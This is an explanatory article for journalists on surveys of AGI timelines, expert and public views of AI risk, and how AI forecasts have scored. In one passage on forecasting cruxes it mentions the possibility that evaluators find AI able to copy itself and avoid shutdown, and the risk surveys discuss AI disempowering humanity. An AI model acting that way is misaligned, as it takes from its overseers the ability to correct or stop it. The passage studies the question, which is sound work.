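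Most of the minority who did expect this thought it would happen within 20 years. About 13% of all respondents expected it within ten years, another 10% in 11 to 20 years, and only 5% after that. The typical believer therefore expected it around 2035. Yet the researchers write in their abstract that Swedes projected AGI "beyond 20 years". Fewer than one in five of those who expected it gave a date that late, so a journalist who read only the abstract would report the wrong date.

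More Swedes expected superintelligent machines that humans can't control (33.9%) than machines that can do every job. Such superintelligent machines should be able to do most jobs, so some respondents may have thought that "all types of jobs" included work that only a person can do, such as a priest's. Experts react similarly to this wording. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047 and every *occupation* by 2116.

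Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have made respondents more skeptical, so the survey can't establish that Swedes are more doubtful than experts. It does show that in 2024 most Swedes did not expect AGI at all.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

Experts' forecasts have moved earlier since 2016, but that alone can't explain the reversal. The 50% date in AI Impacts' surveys moved from 2061 to 2042, which is still 16 years after the date Zhang and Dafoe calculated for the public from their 2018 survey. If Americans had kept their 2018 views, they would still expect such machines sooner than the researchers do. So either the public's forecasts have moved later, or the 2018 survey exaggerated how soon people expected the machines.

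Different definitions probably account for much of the old gap. Zhang and Dafoe asked only about beating the median person at almost all tasks. The researchers' standard was doing every task better and more cheaply, which the blogger Zvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* is a very high bar because it includes more than intellectual tasks.

Zhang and Dafoe rejected this explanation. They thought the gap was too large for definitions to account for, and they reported that a 2017 pilot survey using the researchers' definition had produced similar answers. But the definition they print for the pilot requires only the intelligence of an average human being. That is a much easier standard than the researchers' one, so the pilot can't rule out the explanation. Their argument from the size of the gap also looks weaker now, because researchers' own dates differ by 56 to 69 years depending on whether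 AI Impacts asks about tasks or occupations.

The form of the question may also have made the public's date earlier. Some people say "50%" when they have no idea. The earliest year Zhang and Dafoe asked about was 2028, so each person who answered "50%" for that year moved the calculated date toward it, whatever they expected. In wave 8 the institute asked for a year instead, which avoids this particular problem.

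Careless answers don't seem to explain the LEAP gap. Some members of LEAP's public sample had made forecasts in other studies. Murphy and colleagues compared those with good records to those with bad records, and neither group systematically expected more progress. However, people who have taken part in forecasting studies may differ from the average American, for example in their interest in the news.

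The recent gap between the public and experts is better established than the old one, because LEAP asked both groups the same questions at the same time. Walsh's results suggest that the old gap was partly real, but his non-experts were an unusual sample. Repeating Zhang and Dafoe's questions word for word with a new national sample would be the simplest way to find out how much the public's expectations have changed.

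### What a median of 2050 means

In wave 8, the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this does happen, the median expert expected it in 2050.

The typical expert thinks AGI will probably not have arrived by 2050, even though the median predicted year is 2050. That median applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which has an 80% chance. Half of that 80% falls by 2050, so the overall chance by then is 0.80 × 0.50, or about 40%. Summarizing this as "experts predict AGI in 2050" would therefore be misleading.

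| By the year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

AGI becomes more likely than not once its overall chance passes 50%, which corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is probably around 2057 or 2058.

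These overall figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose there are only three experts:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it arrives | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Cal | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The medians of the first two columns of percentages are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the experts' overall chances is 20%. With different numbers, multiplying the medians could give too low a figure instead. It gives the right answer if the experts who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle of both columns. That pattern seems plausible for LEAP, and the institute could check by multiplying each panelist's own answers before taking the median.

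"Experts predict AGI in 2050" also leaves out how uncertain the experts are. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert gives only a 50% chance that it will come between 2039 and 2065. The question was also about when panelists will agree that a system counts as AGI, which may take them years.

The definition of AGI matters here too. In the main text of its summary, the institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. But a footnote describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Outperforming the best person is much harder than outperforming someone at the 90th percentile. Before printing either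 definition, a journalist should ask the institute which one the panelists saw.

### How far apart informed people are

AI Impacts provides the longest series of expert dates. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it asked researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so differences in wording can't explain much of the shift in their forecasts. Portfolio reports that the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The time remaining until that year fell from 45 years to 18. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

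*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey of researchers. The overall result was about the same as in 2016, but those who answered both surveys moved their collective 50% date later, from 2062 to 2076. Because different people answer each round, the overall date can stay steady even when individuals change their minds, and it can move partly because of who replied.

AI Impacts calculates its date in much the same way that Zhang and Dafoe calculated 2026, so it also isn't the date that the median researcher gave. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgment calls. This may be why *Forecasting AI Progress* gives the result of the 2016 survey as 2058 and other sources give it as 2061. The three-year difference is small compared with the disagreement among researchers, but it is a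 reason not to treat 2042 as exact.

People who reply to such surveys may not be typical of their field. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% of those invited had responded in 2023 and that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might never have opened the survey. If those researchers also expect slower progress, the survey's forecast date is too early. But including more staff from the leading companies would probably make the date even earlier, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

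Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect AGI sooner. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that in April 2025 the median answer to when someone would devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system was 2031. In July 2026 the site's list of AGI questions gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. The expected wait was still about six years, despite more than a year of progress. Over roughly the same period, LEAP's experts came to expect AI to have a greater effect on society by 2040.

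Company leaders give some of the earliest dates. Murphy and colleagues summarize these predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. That range does not cover the prediction of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in August 2025 that AGI might come in five to ten years. LEAP's experts mostly reject such early dates. On average they gave a 23% chance to the fastest of three scenarios for 2030, although according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later revised its account of that question. The experts may be too cautious, since the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations.

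Some researchers outside company leadership also take early AGI dates seriously because AI is doing more of the work in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that by November 2026 Claude had written more than 90% of the code Anthropic was merging. These are not AGI dates, because a system could automate AI research and still do other work, such as law, poorly.

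A small poll in October 2026 produced even earlier estimates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI already exists or will within five years. With so few respondents, the margin of error would be almost ten percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random.

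Some of these researchers apparently gave early dates for AGI even though they doubted current methods. A little over half of the respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 of the 103 gave this answer and also said that AGI already exists or will exist within five years.

| Who answered | When | What would count | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
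| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| The same researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats top-tenth professionals at non-physical work | About 2057 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | 2032 |
| 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at many intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |

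The LEAP date is the estimate from the conditional-median calculation, and the last row gives the period in which the cumulative share of respondents passes 50%.

Definitions don't explain all these differences. LEAP's experts give a date about 15 years later than the AI Impacts researchers, even though LEAP's standard is easier than "every task", since it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's experts also answered more than a year later, so they had seen more progress. One possible reason for their later date is that the institute asked about 2100, which may have made distant years seem more natural. The panel's inclusion of economists and policy specialists may also have contributed, though Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between types of expert.

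### What journalists can say that experts think

A journalist can safely write that 1,580 AI researchers surveyed in late 2024 gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Readers then know who answered, when, and what the date refers to. "Researchers expect AGI by 2042" is worse because it leaves out the probability and the demanding definition. Even specialists can get the definition wrong. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a far easier standard than the one AI Impacts asked about.

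The median LEAP forecast implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. "Most experts think AGI is decades away" is a fair summary of that forecast, but readers who hear it will probably assume that the chance of AGI in the next 13 years is close to zero. Adding the 20% figure would fix this.

The claim that "experts say AGI is only a few years away" is defensible only when it refers to a particular group, such as company leaders. Klein did this when he attributed the expectation to people in AI labs and government. The Cybernews poll would support a similar claim about its 103 respondents, but not about researchers in general.

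Some serious experts do expect AGI soon, contrary to the claim that none do. In the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027. Two thirds of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years.

Experts' expected dates for AGI moved earlier in AI Impacts' surveys from 2016 to 2024. Forecasts on Metaculus did not move earlier between April 2025 and July 2026, nor did those of the researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Columnists who still write that the public expects AGI sooner than experts do are relying on surveys from before ChatGPT.

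## Surveys of how much good or harm people expect from AI

AI experts expect far more good from AI than the American public does. The public worries more than experts about job losses overall and about "major harm" to people, while experts worry more about elections. Surveys don't yet show which group is more worried about extinction, because people give very different answers when the wording changes.

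### The benefits people expect

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares how US adults and AI experts expect AI to affect the country over the next 20 years. Respondents could describe the impact as positive, negative, or equally positive and negative, or say they weren't sure. Among experts, 56% expected a positive impact and 15% a negative one, compared with 17% and 35% among the public.

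The table gives the share who expected AI to have a positive effect on each part of American life.

| Area | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| School education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | 28 |
| News | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

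The two groups differ even more about productivity. Among the experts, 74% thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public. But the experts are more likely than the public to expect AI to harm elections and the news.

Experts may be hopeful because they earn their living from AI. If company pay were the main reason, experts at companies should be much more hopeful than academics, but the difference is small (63% versus 55%). Academics also chose the field, though, so both groups could still share a bias.

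Men and women differ much more. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive impact. The overall figure of 56% implies that men made up about three quarters of the weighted sample. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in wave 8 of LEAP, in April and May 2026. It found that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years. The experts' figure is almost the same as Pew's, but the public's is 25 points higher. The gap between experts and the public is 39 points in Pew's survey and about 16 in LEAP.

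Different answer options could explain some of this, but differences between the samples are a more likely explanation, since some members of LEAP's public sample had taken part in forecasting studies before. Nearly half of Pew's public sample chose "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and a survey that discouraged those answers would push people toward one side. But it would also have moved some of the 29% of experts who chose them, and the experts' figure hardly changed. Opinion may also have shifted between the surveys.

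About two thirds of both the experts and the public on the panel expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of the superforecasters. The experts and the public disagree most about problem-solving, which 72.7% of experts and 48.6% of the public expect AI to improve.

### How big a technology AI will be

LEAP also measures how large respondents expect AI's effect to be, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecasting writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Level 7 is for a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, Level 8 for one of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 for one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, for the epoch, includes the rise of humans.

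Panelists give a probability to each level that AI might reach by 2040. In wave 8 the average expert gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, which adds up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity. The superforecasters' total was about 66%.

The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. To compare the answers, it multiplied each level by its probability and added the results to get an expected level.

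| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts, while the public fell further behind both. The expert and superforecaster figures come from 264 people who answered both times, so a change in who replied can't explain the rise. Expected levels rose by more than one point for 15% of participants but fell by more than one point for 11%.

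The scale measures only the size of AI's expected impact, so a higher score doesn't mean more optimism. Someone who expects AI to end disease and someone who expects it to cause human extinction could both choose Level 10.

### What AI researchers say about extinction

The most widely quoted extinction estimates come from AI Impacts. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its first survey was the 16th "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that the median researcher in that survey gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, and a 20% chance to an "extremely good" one.

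*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round in detail. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, and the mean was 9%.

About 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A reporter who divides researchers into optimists and doomers will therefore misdescribe many of them.

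The survey also gives some support to the view that public debate is badly informed. About 55% of the researchers who were asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet more than half of survey respondents gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 5% chance. Researchers can consistently believe both that the danger is real and that most people worry about it for the wrong reasons.

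Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
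| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should be no higher than the first, because losing control of an advanced AI is only one way that AI could destroy people. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a difference of a few words doubled the median. Perhaps a catastrophe seems likelier when the question describes how it could happen.

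These questions cover both human extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose power over their own affairs. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* reported that, according to over 1,500 researchers, superhuman AI has "a 5 percent chance" of causing human extinction. That leaves out disempowerment and presents the middle of a very wide range of answers as though the researchers agreed on it.

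### Several headlines from one survey

Suppose ten researchers put the chance of disaster at 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 50% and 90%. A journalist could accurately write that the typical (median) researcher sees a 5% risk, that researchers put the risk at 17% on average, that four in ten put it at 10% or more, or that most put it below 10%. The average is well above the median because the two highest estimates make up 80% of the total.

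The 2023 results were similar. On the most general of the direct questions, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Across the four questions about extremely bad outcomes, the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%. In one passage, Grace and colleagues mistakenly write that these people gave "greater than" 10%, a small slip that a reporter could easily copy. Their figures also count everyone who answered exactly 10%, which is a popular round number.

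The apparent trend also depends on the choice of statistic. Portfolio reports that the median on the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A journalist could defensibly report either that researchers' fear of AI had doubled or that it had risen slightly.

The median can jump like this because people prefer round numbers. If 49% of respondents answer 10% or more and everyone else answers 5% or less, the median is 5%. If 2% of respondents then move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%. When AI Impacts combined all three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents had answered at least 10%, so the median was only just 10%. The smaller rise in the mean is probably the better guide to how much opinion changed.

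Quartiles are more informative than any single figure. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the writer Richard Hanania gives the December 2024 quartiles for the estimated chance of disaster as 1%, 10% and 25%. The respondents agree on some points, although Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Three quarters of them gave at least 1%, so most don't think the danger is pure fantasy, and three quarters gave 25% or less, so few think disaster is the most likely outcome.

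Researchers also seem to have become warier of rapid AI progress. In 2023, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

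### Why four months of debate didn't help

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put 80 superforecasters and 89 experts into online teams from June to October 2022. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert said 3%.

Other figures cited from the same tournament come from different questions. The experts' 6% is for extinction from any cause, and the group includes specialists in nuclear war, climate and disease. A figure of 2% is from 21 AI experts in a follow-up survey, where the superforecasters' median was 0.225%.

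The organizers couldn't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so for distant events they rewarded people for guessing what the other participants would say. They also gave prizes for good arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

Some of the reasons were practical. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who thought the organizers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He saw no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. A skeptical participant complained that most of the worried participants had only a surface understanding of the field. Both may be right, since each saw only part of the tournament.

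The two groups also differed from the start. About 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organizers' background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and this may have drawn some people toward that number.

But the groups largely agreed about how fast AI would improve in the near term. Their forecasts for three AI tests in 2030 were almost the same. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters who had to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070 raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to only 1%. They mostly doubted that AGI would kill everyone. Several teams argued that an AI would have to hunt down people who pose no threat to it, including those in deserts, on small islands and in uncontacted tribes.

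### Eleven worried people and eleven skeptics

The institute's next project removed several of these obstacles. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics worked on AI risk alone for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

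Both groups still hardly changed their estimates. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the worried group's drop wasn't clearly due to the debate. Of the six members of that group who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4.

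Both groups thought it likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The skeptics put the probability at 90% and the worried group at 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The skeptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group reasoned that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

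So the skeptics were less complacent than one might think from the 0.12% estimate. When the question covered the next thousand years and included very low well-being or the loss of half the population, their median estimate was 30%, close to the worried group's 40%. One skeptic described a 1% risk as high.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change their minds. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring discovery that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the discovery isn't made, she should raise her estimate to 29.7%, because her two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current one (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). A good crux brings the two sides closer on average across its possible outcomes.

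One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 points to about 21.5. Much of the disagreement will therefore probably continue past 2030, whatever happens before then.

### Why the estimates can't be combined

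| Who answered | When | Event | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | The same | No deadline | 10% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| 11 skeptics | 2023 | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | 0.12% |
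| 11 worried participants | 2023 | The same | 2100 | 20% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

A world in which machines rule over eight billion living people would count as a disaster only in the first two rows and the last. The deadlines also differ, and the groups answered up to three and a half years apart, during which AI changed a great deal.

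The 59 safety leaders were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on existential risks. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%. People rarely choose to work on a danger they consider negligible, so the median was almost certain to be high. Respondents also interpreted the question differently from one another. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which the respondent thought might not make the future bad.

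Groups chosen in other ways can give very different answers. Before the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares asked the audience nearly the same question that the 2023 researchers had answered. The audience's median was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited their groups for their opposing views, so the groups' answers of 20% and 0.12% show how far apart informed people can be, but not how common either view is.

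An average of these figures would mostly depend on who was invited to take part. The midpoint between 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, far from what either group believes. By coincidence, that is also the researchers' median for 2024, so a careless reporter could mistake the match for confirmation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so a forecasting record doesn't settle whom to believe about that risk either.

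Journalists would therefore do better to report two estimates than one, because a single figure would hide the disagreement among informed people. They could fairly write that AI researchers surveyed in 2024 gave a median 10% chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, while superforecasters in 2022 put the chance of near-total extinction by 2100 at under 1%.

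People can also give low estimates of the risk from AI and still take it seriously. Both superforecasters and experts in the XPT gave AI the largest share when they had to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major threats to humanity.

### Polls of public concern

Most Americans agree that AI might destroy humanity when pollsters raise the possibility. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Yahoo News and YouGov asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely this was, and 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. In the same poll, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that people would lose control of AI. More than half of Americans were concerned about existential threats from AI in a 2024 survey cited by NDTV. That survey was by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers.

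The answer options strongly affect the results. In Pew's survey, 35% of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause "major harm to humans". This is lower than the YouGov figure for the destruction of humanity, a much more extreme event, because the YouGov figure also includes people who answered "somewhat likely".

These are all *prompted* answers, because the pollster brought up the danger. Pollsters can also ask an open question, such as what the most important problem facing the country is, and record whatever people say. Someone may agree that AI could destroy humanity and still answer "prices" or "immigration" when asked this way. Politicians pay attention to the open answers because they show what people have on their minds.

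Neither Pew nor YouGov measured whether the public is preoccupied with AI. The YouGov poll gives some reason to doubt that it is, since 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, though people can also use a product they fear.

### Where the public is more worried than experts

The public rates some harms higher than experts do and others lower, as Pew's results show.

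| Expected harm over 20 years | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| Fewer jobs for teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Fewer jobs for lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Damage to elections | 50% | 61% |
| Damage to the news people get | 51% | 56% |
| Major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |

The public worries more than experts do about jobs in general, but experts are almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer truck drivers. The experts' views are consistent if they expect AI to create enough new jobs to roughly offset the ones it eliminates. The public may have missed some specific threats, or experts may be too confident that new jobs will appear.

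In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of the AI researchers surveyed said the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserves substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Fewer, 73%, said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

When asked for a number, the public hasn't looked especially alarmed about extinction. The median American puts the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, from any cause. The AI researchers' median is 10% for AI alone, though that estimate has no deadline and includes disempowerment. The public does seem more worried than the researchers in polls that use words instead of numbers, where 53% call extinction at least somewhat likely, but "somewhat likely" may mean 5% to one person and 60% to another.

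Even the public's estimates are unstable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the XPT's organizers, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. When the question included examples of the odds of very rare events, the estimates were almost a million times lower than with another form of the question. Many people apparently have no settled number in mind, so poll results may mostly reflect how the question was worded.

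## How published forecasts of AI progress have scored

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while some company leaders predicted systems that did not arrive by the dates they gave. A group of AI enthusiasts who made forecasts for 2025 came close on most test scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Most forecasts of AGI cannot be scored yet, so the scores mainly measure how well people who argue about AGI predict smaller questions.

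### Two ways to score a probability

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

This rule gives forecasters a reason to say what they think. If the forecaster believes the event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, she scores 0 when she is right and 1 when she is wrong, so her expected score worsens to 0.30.

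The *logarithmic score* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. A 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.69. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is certain and wrong. The Brier score for that forecast is 1, and later successes can lower the forecaster's average, but the logarithmic score is infinite, so the average stays infinite.

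*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a Metaculus tournament in which people made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI research between December 2018 and December 2019. Their average Brier score was 0.146, which at least beats the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. But many of the questions had not yet resolved, and the ones that resolve first may be easier than the rest.

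### The Mathematical Olympiad

XPT participants forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts had given that result an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

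| | Superforecasters | Experts | Anyone who said 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the result | 2.3% | 8.6% | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.77 | 2.45 | 0.69 |

Both groups' Brier scores were almost as bad as possible. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly, because the experts' 8.6% is nearly four times the other group's 2.3%. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally on this subject should now favor the experts by about 79 to 21.

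One event can't show that either group was badly calibrated. Events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% happen about once in 43 times, and the tournament had 172 questions, so a few such surprises were likely. If the AI systems had fallen short, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better than the experts (0.0005 versus 0.007), and few people would have written about it.

### Thirty-eight resolved questions

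The Forecasting Research Institute has scored forecasts of four AI results, of which the Olympiad result was the least expected. The other three are results on tests of language models: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
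|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results clearly aren't independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected, which probably affected all four. The table is therefore closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together would make the experts' probability for the whole set about 65 times the superforecasters', but that calculation assumes the results are independent.

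The experts' lead also disappears when we count all 38 tournament questions that had known answers by mid-2025, including those on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. A few questions can't establish that, but they are a reason not to conclude from the AI results alone that experts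 forecast better.

The institute also questioned educated members of the public, who did much worse. Their typical score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, roughly the distance between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%. Journalists who want to know how fast AI is likely to improve therefore have good reason to prefer surveys of experts or experienced forecasters to public polls.

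But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the recent trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

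Political experts have had the same trouble. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites a long-term study in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude extrapolation. The paper adds that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular, so trends may be especially useful for forecasting there. A columnist who expects AI to stall or leap ahead next year should therefore explain why they expect the trend to break.

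### Accuracy and views on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of any of several risks by 2100. This matters more to the dispute over stakes than any of the accuracy scores. Nobody can score an extinction estimate directly, but if the most accurate participants had mostly given low estimates, that would have been some reason to believe low estimates. Their record doesn't favor either side, so readers have to judge the arguments.

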